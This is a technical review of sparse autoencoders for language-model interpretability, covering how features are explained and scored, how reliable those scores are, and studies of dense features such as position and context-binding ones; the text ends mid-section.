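# Sparse autoencoder features that resist human explanation, and the concepts that optimising for interpretability can leave out

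## What a sparse autoencoder does and what it means to explain a feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, to try to break those states into parts that a person can read. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside a network to try to work out how it gets from input to output. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies on language processing alone.

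A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer of the model computes a vector of numbers, called the activation. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, also has a running vector, called the residual stream, that each layer reads from and adds to. These numbers represent the properties the model uses to predict the next token, such as that the text is in Korean or that a bracket is still open. In this report, a concept is any such property, whether or not anyone has found it. It is difficult to find out which numbers represent which concept.

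### Neurons with several meanings

Some neurons, the single entries of a layer's vector, carry one concept. Others respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the image classifier Inception v1, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that polysemantic neurons are not necessarily a failure of training.

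The best-known explanation for this is superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses a pigeonhole argument: if a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, the concepts cannot each have their own neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that a network can instead store more concepts than it has dimensions. The paper trained a tiny network to store five concepts of differing importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and did not store the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

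Five directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other, so when one concept is present, concepts with nearby directions look slightly present too. This interference does little harm if the concepts rarely occur together. A real model also has far more room than a plane, because it has many more dimensions. A space of n dimensions holds only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

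Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what carries over from toy networks to real ones, and Bricken and colleagues call superposition one potential cause of mixed neurons. Still, the possibility of superposition is a good reason to look for directions, which are particular combinations of neurons, instead of looking at neurons one by one.

### From an activation to a few features and back

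An SAE is a way of searching for those directions. It has two halves, and Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write them like this:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is the activation, a vector of n numbers. The encoder matrix W_enc has M rows, with M much larger than n, and each row is a template. Multiplying x by a row gives a score for how well x matches that template, the bias b_enc shifts the score up or down, and σ sets weak matches to zero. The result f(x) is a list of M numbers, nearly all zero. The decoder multiplies each non-zero number by a direction, stored as a column of W_dec, then adds the results and a bias to get x̂, an approximation of x. One unit of this network, together with its decoder direction, is called a feature, or a latent in many papers.

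Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make a loss small:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which measures how much of the activation the SAE fails to rebuild. The second term penalises feature activity, and the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. In early SAEs, S was the sum of the feature values (the L1 norm) and σ was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The L1 penalty also pushes down the values of features that should be strongly active. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values for each token. A JumpReLU SAE gives each feature its own threshold, sets values below it to zero, leaves values above it unchanged, and penalises the number of active features (L0) directly.

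Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that, for a given training method and number of features, having fewer active features typically makes the reconstruction worse.

For example, suppose an activation has two entries, x = (1.3, 1.5), and an SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions as its templates, and all biases are zero. The matches are then 1.3, 1.5 and 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.98. A TopK SAE with k = 1 keeps only the largest match, so f(x) = (0, 0, 1.98), and the decoder returns 1.98 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (1.19, 1.58). This differs from x by about (0.11, −0.08), a squared error of about 0.02.

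A JumpReLU SAE with a threshold of 1.6 on every feature gives the same result. Lowering every bias to −1.6 would also leave a ReLU SAE with one active feature, but that feature's value would be 0.38 instead of 1.98, so the reconstruction would be far too small.

The same activation also has an exact description, as 1.3 times the direction of feature 1 plus 1.5 times that of feature 2. Whether the exact version counts as better depends on λ, the penalty for each active feature. When λ is 0.1, the single-feature version has a loss of 0.12 and the exact one 0.20. When λ is 0.01, the losses are 0.03 and 0.02, so the exact version is better. Which features count as present in this token therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of λ.

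Real SAEs do this on a much larger scale. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into anywhere from 512 to 131,072 features. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million features on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4.

### How a feature gets its explanation

The toy calculation did not depend on what the three features mean, and neither does a trained SAE, whose features are numbered but not labelled. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for interpretability methods, lists the features' lack of obvious meanings as a caveat. Meanings have to be assigned afterwards, usually by another language model when there are millions of features.

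Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a typical procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens of text through the model and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they took 40 passages of 32 tokens each, marked the tokens on which the feature was active, and asked a language model for a short description of what the passages had in common. It described one feature as words for positions in American football, specifically the tight end. A language model then judged, from the description alone, which new passages would activate the feature. The feature's interpretability score measures how well it did this. The researchers put the cost of writing the descriptions at 200 dollars per million features.

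The language model will produce a description even when no good one exists. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) lists the descriptions of the first five features in one SAE, where the order of features is arbitrary. Two of them, "legal terms and court case references" and words beginning with "w", sound like real findings. But a third, "actions performed by a subject or object", covers most verbs and predicted the feature's activity slightly worse than chance.

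Paulo and colleagues found that showing only the passages that activate a feature most strongly often gives a precise description that fails on the other passages, while sampling across the whole range of activation strengths can give one that is too broad to mean much. They also expect the 32-token window to work poorly for features that depend on longer stretches of text.

### Sparsity as a stand-in for understanding

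The loss contains terms for reconstruction and sparsity, but none for whether a person can understand the result. Gao and colleagues say that reconstruction and sparsity are not the ultimate objective. Bricken and colleagues spent some time looking for a single metric for whether an SAE was working, including one based on information theory, but found nothing satisfactory. They used several signals instead, including reading features by hand.

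SAEs are made sparse partly because sparsity is supposed to make their features easier to understand. The intuition, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*, is that a large body of text covers a huge number of concepts, but any one passage contains only a few. If the SAE may use only a few features at a time, each feature should therefore end up matching one concept. There is evidence that this often works. Cunningham and colleagues found that SAE features from the residual stream had clearly higher interpretability scores than single neurons, random directions and the output of two standard statistical decompositions, although the advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last one.

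This seems to be a useful assumption rather than a law. Gao and colleagues mention a limiting case in which it fails. An SAE with unlimited features, only one of them active at a time, could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a feature for every possible vector. It would be as sparse as an SAE can be, but it would have no structure to understand.

Bricken and colleagues ran into a related problem when they tried to build readable language models directly, by training them so that very few neurons were active at once. Even when only one neuron was active at a time, the neurons still had mixed meanings. To explain this, they suppose that four equally common situations, A to D, each call for a different next token, and that the model has one neuron which is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise,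 for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7. They argue that SAEs avoid this problem because an SAE learns to rebuild activations rather than predict tokens. That may well be right, but it means the readability depends on the rest of the set-up as well as on sparsity.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) observe in *Evaluating Explanations* that sparsity measures parsimony, the number of things an explanation invokes, and so treats very simple and very complex things alike. In an SAE, a feature for apostrophes and a feature that would take a page to describe each add one to the count.

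### Three questions about a feature

When people say that a feature is interpretable, they may be answering any of three questions, and it helps to pull them apart.

An SAE learns from a model's activations, so a feature could in principle reflect a pattern in the training text that the model never uses. Bricken and colleagues tested for this with a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. When they ablated the feature by subtracting it from the activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. This is good evidence that the feature has a real role in the model, though the model had only one layer and they chose the feature because it was easy to analyse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, drawing on earlier work, warn that other features may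 help reconstruct the activations but have little effect on what the model does.

Whether a person can recognise when a feature is active is a separate question from whether its meaning fits into a few words. The two are easy to confuse because the usual procedure goes straight to a verbal description. Peng and colleagues link them by definition, since they take an interpretable feature to track a single concept and specify concepts through descriptions in natural language. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, reject this link. They call a feature interpretable if a person can intuitively tell the texts that activate it from those that do not, whether or not the person can put the difference into words. Their view seems more plausible, because people recognise plenty of things, such as a friend's handwriting, that they could not describe well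 enough for a stranger to recognise.

A feature can also be real and pass neither of the other tests. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as properties a human can understand, but hesitated because of cases like AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold. If it had discovered some important chemical structure, people might well not understand it at first. Whether a feature can be explained can also depend on whether one looks at the texts that activate it or at its effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature with no simple description in terms of the texts that activate it, although its effect is easily described as making the model produce words related to reputation.

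A feature with a poor explanation may be an artefact of training that corresponds to nothing the model uses, a real feature that somebody has explained badly, or a real feature for which no short explanation exists. Telling these apart takes work. Bricken and colleagues report features that made no sense to them until they looked harder. An explanation can also score well despite being much too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the explanation "stop" scored well.

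### Two claims

The first claim to test is that some concepts that matter to a model's computation resist explanation, in the strong sense that no short description would be adequate. Supporting this claim requires cases where a feature or direction demonstrably affects the model and serious attempts to describe it have failed. Finding many badly labelled features is not enough, because the features could be noise or the labelling method could be poor.

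The other claim is that optimising for interpretability leaves some of these concepts out. This could happen during training, if the penalty for activating a feature is larger than the resulting reduction in reconstruction error. It could also happen afterwards, if researchers keep the features with convincing explanations and set the rest aside. Either would matter to anyone who wants a complete list of what a model represents.

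This claim is harder to test because the evidence would have to concern what is missing. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that when a search for a feature fails, the cause may be the layer the researcher chose, the constraints on the SAE, its training data or the way it encodes each activation. The model may still have the concept and use it.

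## How explainability is measured and what a low score means

We can show that serious attempts to describe a feature have failed only if we can tell a good description from a bad one. Most researchers use interpretability scores for this, which they compute in several ways.

### Predicting a feature from its explanation

The oldest version is simulation, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023 for explaining neurons. The judge, usually a language model, gets the explanation and a passage, and predicts how strongly the feature is active on each token. The score is the correlation between the real values a and the predicted values p, over all tokens in all the passages:

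r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)² )

Here ā and p̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the feature, and a score near 0 means they hardly track it. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, notes that multiplying every prediction by the same positive number, or adding a constant, leaves the score unchanged. The judge therefore has to get the pattern right but not the scale.

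Simulation takes a lot of compute because it requires a prediction for every token. Researchers usually run it on a small sample of passages, combining those where the feature is most active with some random ones. Paulo and colleagues devised two tests, detection and fuzzing, that take less compute because they require only yes-or-no answers.

In detection, the judge gets the explanation and five unmarked passages, and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in each one. If the explanation is about the tight end in American football, the judge should predict activity in a passage about the Patriots player Rob Gronkowski but not in one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens marked, and the judge assesses whether the explanation fits those tokens.

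Paulo and colleagues scored each feature on 100 passages that activate it, ten from each tenth of its range of activation strengths, and 100 that do not. With equal numbers of each, the share of correct answers is the same as the balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ (sensitivity + specificity)

Sensitivity is the share of activating passages that the judge correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of inactive passages that it correctly identifies. Random guessing gives 0.5.

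The three tests often disagree, so an explanation can score well on one and still have a large gap. Across 800 explanations, the rank correlation between fuzzing and simulation was 0.75, but between detection and simulation it was only 0.44. One feature, active on verbs such as "is", scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. Its explanation was right about the kind of word but vague about the context, so the judge could approve a marked verb but could not tell which passages would activate the feature. Another feature, for web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because the judge recognised a marked link but could not tell which part of it would activate the feature.

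### Too broad and too narrow

An explanation can be too broad or too narrow, and some measures detect only one of these errors. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active on pictures of pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If a measure uses only the pictures that activate the neuron, "animal" gets a perfect score despite being too broad, because the two dogs and the cat are all animals. If it uses only the pictures that fit the explanation, "dog" gets a perfect score despite being too narrow, because both dogs activate the neuron.

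Intersection over union avoids both mistakes. It divides the number of pictures that both fit the explanation and activate the neuron by the number that do at least one of these. The explanation "pet" scores 1, "dog" scores 0.67 and "animal" scores 0.5.

Oikarinen and colleagues then checked 18 measures by making correct explanations too narrow or too broad. Only five measures passed, including correlation and intersection over union. But correlation failed when they computed it on the usual mixture of top-activating and random passages.

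Detection includes inactive passages, so it can in principle catch explanations that are too broad. But Paulo and colleagues point out that random inactive passages make the test too easy. Most features are active on less than 0.1% of the text, and a random passage is unlikely to contain the relevant word. This would explain why "stop" scored well as an explanation of the "don't stop" feature, since few of the random passages would have contained "stop" in any other phrase.

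### Spotting the impostor

Paulo and Belrose wanted a test that does not require a written explanation, partly because the prompt and model chosen to write one affect the result. They adapted a test from research on topic models. The evaluator sees five passages of 32 tokens each. Four activate the feature with similar strength, and the fifth, the impostor, does not activate it. The active tokens are marked in the four passages, and random tokens are marked in the impostor. The evaluator has to pick the impostor, and random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

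The researchers trained SAEs on four layers of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters, and took the test themselves on 56 features, with 10 to 20 questions for most features. They averaged 65% correct, and 78% on passages from the strongest tenth of the feature's range. A third of the features scored above 80%, and about one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the same test, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human ones. The humans mostly did somewhat better, so Claude did not seem to be finding patterns that people could not. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, averaged 27%.

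One in seven is a rough figure, because it amounts to only eight features and ten questions are a small sample. A person who could spot the impostor 40% of the time would still score below 30% on about one run in six by bad luck. But the average of 65% is far above chance, so many of these features are clearly recognisable.

Paulo and Belrose take the result to support their view that a feature can be recognisable even if it can't be put into words. The result shows that people can sort the texts without being given a description, but a description could still exist, because someone who spots the impostor may have silently noticed that the other four texts are all about money. Better evidence would be a set of features for which people do well at this test but every written explanation fails.

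The test also requires little precision. The impostor comes from passages that activate other features, and most of these will be about something else, so a vague sense of the topic is often enough to spot it.

In a variation, all five passages activated the feature, four very strongly and one very weakly. If a feature only marked whether one thing was present, the weak passage should look like the others. Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weak passage 51% of the time. This suggests that weak activity often means something different from strong activity, or that it is noisier. Either would make it hard to describe both in one sentence.

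### Replacing a layer with its explanations

A much harder test is whether the explanations can replace the part of the network that computes the features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried this on the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained a transcoder, which is built like an SAE but predicts part of a layer's output from its input. It had 32,768 features, with 32 active on each token. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature. Llama 3 8B then read the explanations one at a time, along with the text, and predicted how active each feature should be on the last token. The researchers fed these predictions through the rest of the transcoder and back into Pythia. For 10,000 passages, this took 327 million predictions.

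With feature values predicted from the explanations, Pythia's loss was close to its loss when the output was replaced with zeros, and similar to that of a version of Pythia with only 10 to 15% of its training. If the explanations had captured what the features do, Pythia would have performed about as well as it does with the transcoder's real feature values. Even with the real values, Pythia performed only about as well as it had a quarter of the way through training, so some of the damage came from the transcoder. An SAE on the residual stream gave similar results.

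Paulo and Belrose mainly blame false alarms. On each token, 32 features are active and 32,736 are not. If the judge is right about 99% of the inactive features, it still wrongly predicts that about 327 of them are active, ten times the number that really are. The specificity they measured, meaning the share of inactive features judged correctly, was only about 80%. The following table shows what this means, generously assuming that the judge also catches all 32 active features.

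| Specificity | False alarms per token | Share of predicted features that are really active | Score on a balanced sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6,547 | 0.5% | 0.90 |
| 99% | 327 | 9% | 0.995 |
| 99.9% | 33 | 49% | 0.9995 |

A balanced sample understates false alarms because it contains as many active cases as inactive ones. With 100 of each, a specificity of 80% produces 20 false alarms against 100 correct detections, so the explanation looks good. In the model, inactive features outnumber active ones by about a thousand to one, so the same error rate produces about 200 false alarms for each correct detection. Even at 99.9% specificity, about half of the features predicted to be active would be inactive.

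The researchers tried to correct for this by rescaling the predictions to roughly match how often and how strongly each feature is really active. This removed most of the false alarms but also many of the correct predictions. The results described above include this correction. Without it, Pythia performed as if it had barely been trained.

The scores were still somewhat informative. Explanations with higher detection scores had higher specificity and sensitivity, and replacing only the best-scoring features did less harm than replacing the same number at random. But an explanation that scores well on a balanced sample can still be far from complete.

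Paulo and Belrose conclude that explanations need much more detail, and suggest writing them by contrasting very similar features. This seems right, although the choice of judge may also have contributed to the poor results. The judge was a close relative of the small Llama model that did so badly at spotting impostors, and a more capable model might have done better with the same explanations. The experiment is strong evidence that one-sentence explanations are inadequate for this purpose, but only weak evidence that no adequate description exists.

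### Features that miss some of their own texts

Sometimes an explanation is reasonable, but the feature only partly matches it. For instance, a feature might activate on only an arbitrary subset of harmful requests. Reading the texts that activate it would not reveal this, because they don't include the requests it misses.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how common this is. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a feature and asked it to write ten more of the same kind, without giving it an explanation. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. (This is a property of the feature, unlike the sensitivity in balanced accuracy, which is a property of the judge's answers.)

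One study tested 2,061 features on new passages meant to activate them. The features came from an SAE with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Most did well, but of the 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new passages were bad imitations, human raters compared 62 that had failed to activate their feature with real examples that do activate it. The raters judged 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% for passages that do activate the feature.

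The standard score probably misses low sensitivity, as it misses broad explanations, because the random inactive passages rarely include any that the feature should have responded to. Tian and colleagues also found features with high sensitivity but low interpretability scores. When they inspected these by hand, most seemed interpretable, and the low scores came mainly from noise in the automated evaluation.

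Average sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider, so adding features does not solve the problem. True sensitivity could be even lower than these averages, because the researchers left out rare features and features that stopped activating when the passage was shortened. This removed 79% of the features in the million-feature SAE, and the remaining ones were probably simpler than average.

### How much of a score comes from the pipeline

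How noisy are the scores? van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features at a time, on two language models, while changing one part of the procedure and keeping the rest fixed. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

An ICC of 1 means each feature keeps its score when the procedure changes. An ICC near 0 means the score barely depends on which feature was tested, and estimates can be slightly negative. The researchers consider an ICC below 0.5 poor.

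Across new random samples of passages from the same text collection, the intraclass correlation (ICC) was between −0.05 and 0.18 for simulation and detection scores. The ten best features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Rewording the explanation made little difference to these two scores, with an ICC of 0.82 or more, but it changed fuzzing scores a lot. In every test, the choices of text, sample, explainer and wording together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did.

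Some of this variation is not error, since a feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia than on GitHub. That does not explain differences between two samples from the same collection, though small samples may be partly responsible for those. Van der Ben and colleagues used about 320,000 tokens from each collection, compared with the 10 million that Paulo and colleagues used, and a rare feature may be active only a few times in a sample that small.

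The averages were much steadier. On Pythia 160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four very different text collections. A claim about the average feature in an SAE may therefore hold despite this noise, but a single low score is poor evidence that a particular feature resists explanation.

Chen found a different weakness in fuzzing scores stored on Neuronpedia, a public library of features. Most of the activating passages had been cropped so that the strongest token was exactly in the middle. A rule that outputs yes whenever the middle token is marked, without using the explanation, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on 500 features of GPT-2 small, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had done the judging. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code, and part of the reconstruction is uncertain. A rule that only counts the marks does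 not depend on that part, and it reached 0.969.

The judges were not necessarily relying on the position of the mark. They rarely followed it when it pointed to the wrong answer, though there were only 16 such cases per judge. Chen also found no evidence that cropping changed which features scored best under a different judge. But a score of 0.84 is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule with no access to the explanation gets 0.98. Chen recommends reporting the result of the best such rule next to every score, and also checks how well the judge does when the explanations are shuffled between features. On passages cut at random positions, one judge had a simulation score of 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, which is good evidence that it was using them.

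### Several meanings under one description

SAEs are supposed to separate the meanings that neurons mix, but some SAE features still mix them. *MetaSAEs* (2026) reports one feature active on both baked cookies and browser cookies, and another active on "too" in both "too hot" and "me too". In the same paper, a different training method gave each of these meanings its own feature.

An explanation can miss one of a feature's meanings without scoring lower. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens, and an explanation that mentions only Socrates. If the test passages are a random sample of text, they will probably contain neither, and the judge will be right every time by answering no. Including a representative sample of activating passages fixes this, because the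 judge will then miss the ones about Los Angeles.

Zhang and Wang propose a test that always covers a feature's whole range. The judge gets one passage with low activity, one with medium and one with high, and must order them using only the explanation. Guessing succeeds one time in six. They applied the test to features from more than 600 SAEs, and compared the quarter of features that account for the largest share of total activity with the rest. The judge got the order right 61.8% of the time for that quarter and 64.1% for the rest. The gap persisted when they asked for longer explanations or used different language models on smaller sets of SAEs, although two of the seven types of SAE did not show it.

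The most active features may score lower because they are more likely to mix several meanings. But the gap is small, and a feature with a single meaning that is hard to put into words would also score badly. The ranking test cannot distinguish these two cases. Allowing the explainer more than one answer would help, as *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) does by giving each feature a set of descriptions. If "cookies, either the food or the kind that websites store" predicts a feature well, that feature is not hard to explain once two descriptions are allowed.

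### Finding the cause of a low score

A low score may come from the sample, the explainer, the judge or the feature. The easiest check is to score the same explanation again on new passages, preferably with a better judge. If the score varies widely, it is weak evidence about the feature.

If the score stays low, the next possible cause to check is a poor explanation. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature for which the explainer, given passages from the whole range of activation strengths, wrote something about prepositions, articles and words for possession. That explanation scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, barely better than guessing. Given only the strongest passages, the explainer wrote that the feature was about food, often leftovers, and this explanation scored 0.89 on both. Someone who saw only the first explanation might have concluded that the feature was noise. Sampling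 from the whole range worked better for a feature to do with the word "buffer", so both sampling methods are worth trying.

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to tell a bad description from a feature with several meanings. It measures clarity by having a language model write new texts from the description and checking whether they activate the feature. It measures purity by checking whether the texts that strongly activate the feature all fit the description. One feature was active on the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Its purity was high because the activating texts all mentioned a belt, but its clarity was low because ordinary sentences about belts did not activate it. The description needed to be more specific. Another feature had low purity even though its description captured its main meaning, because unrelated texts also activated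 it. A more specific description would not have fixed this, but adding a second description might.

A stronger explainer also helps, up to a point. Puri and colleagues found that average purity rose from 0.35 with a Llama model of one billion parameters to 0.70 with one of 70 billion, but GPT-4o added only another 0.03. Paulo and colleagues similarly found that explanations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as those by Llama 3.1 70B or by a human. Scores might have levelled off because the remaining features are hard to describe, or because the models and procedure were limited. These models all date from 2024, and they wrote their explanations after a single look at a few dozen passages at most. *SAGE* (2025) describes an agent that proposes several explanations, tests them against the SAE and revises them, which is closer to what a careful person would do. A feature that the standard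 procedure fails to explain may still be explainable with a more thorough method.

Like the one for reputation, other features may be easier to describe by their effects than by the inputs that activate them. Paulo and colleagues tested for this by adding a feature's direction to the activations and measuring how well an explanation matched the change in the model's output. Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better than average on this test, so some of them had probably been described by their inputs when their effects were easier to describe.

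None of these tests shows whether the feature is noise. Finding out requires ablating the feature and checking whether the model's predictions change more than they do after removing a random direction of the same size. If the predictions barely change, the feature probably has no meaning to find. The interpretability score can't replace this check, because even SAEs trained on randomly initialised models can score well.

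The remaining features affect the model but keep scoring badly with good explainers and judges, even when they are given several descriptions or a description of their effects. Intruder detection can help distinguish between them. If people can reliably spot the intruder, the feature has a pattern they recognise but have not managed to put into words, perhaps because no word for it exists. If they cannot, the feature may have no pattern that people can recognise, or the pattern may not fit into 32 tokens, so the test is worth repeating with longer passages before concluding that nobody can understand the feature.

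## Features that do a job inside the model and mark no topic

Explanations of a feature usually assume that the passages activating it share something a reader can see. This works well for a feature such as the one for positions in American football. But a model's activations represent more than the text's topic. They may also encode the current position in a sentence, or the model's confidence in its prediction of the next word. A feature for one of these could be active in passages about football, tax law and cookery, and an explainer that looks for a shared topic would then write something vague or wrong.

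The best-studied examples are dense features, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. They are also hard to score, because detection needs passages where the feature is inactive, and dense features leave hardly any. If a feature is active on a random 10% of tokens, the chance that a 32-token passage contains none of them is 0.9³², or about 3%. If it is active on 30%, the chance is about one in 90,000. Real activity is often clustered, which leaves more inactive passages than this calculation suggests, but detection is still poorly suited to these features.

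Researchers have often assumed that dense features are noise, and some have added a penalty to SAE training to remove them. If these features are noise, their low scores are not evidence that anything in the model resists explanation.

### Where dense features come from

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense features come from the language model or from the way SAEs learn. They trained an SAE on layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, and found the subspace spanned by the directions of its dense features. They then removed the part of every activation in this subspace and trained a new SAE on what remained.

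The new SAE developed far fewer dense features than the first, which suggests that they are not only a by-product of training. As a control, the researchers deleted the subspace of an equal number of non-dense features, which did not have the same effect. The result was the same for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 features. The number of dense features stabilised within about 100,000 steps, and longer training did not remove them.

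This is good evidence that dense features come from something in the activations. The control could have been stricter. It matched the number of directions but not how much of the activation they carry, and a direction used on a third of all tokens probably carries more than a rarely used one. The test also does not show whether the model uses what is in the subspace, or whether each dense feature means anything by itself.

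Many dense features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. To measure this, Sun and colleagues compared each feature i with every other feature j and took the highest value of

s = cos(encoder i, encoder j) × cos(decoder i, decoder j)

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. If two features have encoder vectors with a similarity of −0.97 and decoder vectors with a similarity of −0.98, the product is 0.95. Two nearly identical features would also get a high value, but the researchers found no such duplicates. Most dense features scored above 0.9, particularly those active on more than 30% of tokens. The pattern appeared in both GPT-2 and Gemma, and in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

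A feature's value cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that varies in both directions from some midpoint. Someone who explains the two features separately may not notice that each represents half of the same quantity.

### What dense features keep track of

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense features of Gemma 2 2B into six classes, using an automated test for each.

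Position features track how far the current token is from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. The researchers measured the activations along each dense feature's direction in 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens, and looked for a rank correlation stronger than 0.4 with the distance from the last full stop, the last newline or the beginning of the text. Sentence and paragraph features appeared mainly before layer 10, while whole-text features appeared throughout the model. One paragraph feature did not respond to newlines that the researchers had inserted only for formatting, so it seems to track real paragraph breaks. It makes sense that position features are dense, because every token has a position, which always slightly affects what comes next.

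Other dense features, mostly in early layers, separate words that carry meaning (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) from grammatical words such as "the" and "in". A token's group predicted the activity of many of these features fairly well, with an AUC of about 0.8 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but left much of it unexplained.

In the last layer, some features raise or lower the scores of possible next tokens according to their first letter. Sun and colleagues found 114 features for which at least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens began with the same character. Of these, 21 were dense, a fifth of all dense features in that layer. One was active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of its 100 most affected tokens began with R. The text that activates it need not contain an R, because the feature concerns the next token. Someone reading only the words that activate the feature would be unlikely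 to work this out, but a list of the affected tokens makes it obvious.

One opposed pair of these features reproduces most of the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. Making the SAE larger or changing its sparsity did not remove the features or produce many more of them. Sun and colleagues could not readily interpret them, and describing them mathematically does not establish what they are for.

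Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a similar exercise on a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts the outputs of several layers instead of one. The researchers inspected the ten densest of its 30 million features and found plausible readings for six, including features for content words, newlines, commas and tokens that are unlikely to end a sentence. They were surprised to find any interpretable dense features, since a transcoder with so many features might have split each into many sparser ones. They did not find opposed pairs, but note that there was no logical reason to expect them in a transcoder. These are informal readings of ten features, without scores, but they make it less likely that readable dense features are limited to one kind of SAE.

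The remaining two classes are context-binding features and entropy-regulating features. They show most clearly how a feature can play a role in the model without marking a topic.

### Features that change topic with the text

In the middle layers, Sun and colleagues noticed pairs of opposed features that were active on long runs of tokens and whose apparent topics depended on the text. In one text, the first feature of a pair in layer 12 was active on facts about casinos and the second on a search for a buyer. In another, the first was active on healthcare and the second on a press conference.

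The researchers asked a language model to explain the first feature from five examples at a time. The explanations were specific when all five examples came from the same text (such as mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet) and vague when they came from different texts (such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts").

Sun and colleagues suggest that these pairs bind to the main ideas of the text the model is reading and track which idea is active. If so, they are a little like the word "it". A list of everything "it" has referred to would be useless as a definition, but the word's function is easy to explain.

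To test this, they gave Gemma passages of at least 400 tokens and had it continue each one three times, once normally and once while steering towards each feature of a pair. To steer, they first removed the activation's components along the pair's directions, then added one feature's direction at twice its earlier strength in that text. Another language model judged whether each continuation was more like the passages that had activated the first feature or the second, or whether this was unclear.

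When steering switched the judge's answer from one feature to the other, the switch was in the intended direction 76.5% of the time for features 14906 and 14599 in layer 12, and 81.5% of the time for a pair in layer 13. If the choice of feature had made no difference, both figures should have been about 50%.

They then gave the judge examples from other texts instead of the same text. Across the eleven pairs that had responded best to steering, the share of "unclear" answers rose from 2–5% to 53–80%.

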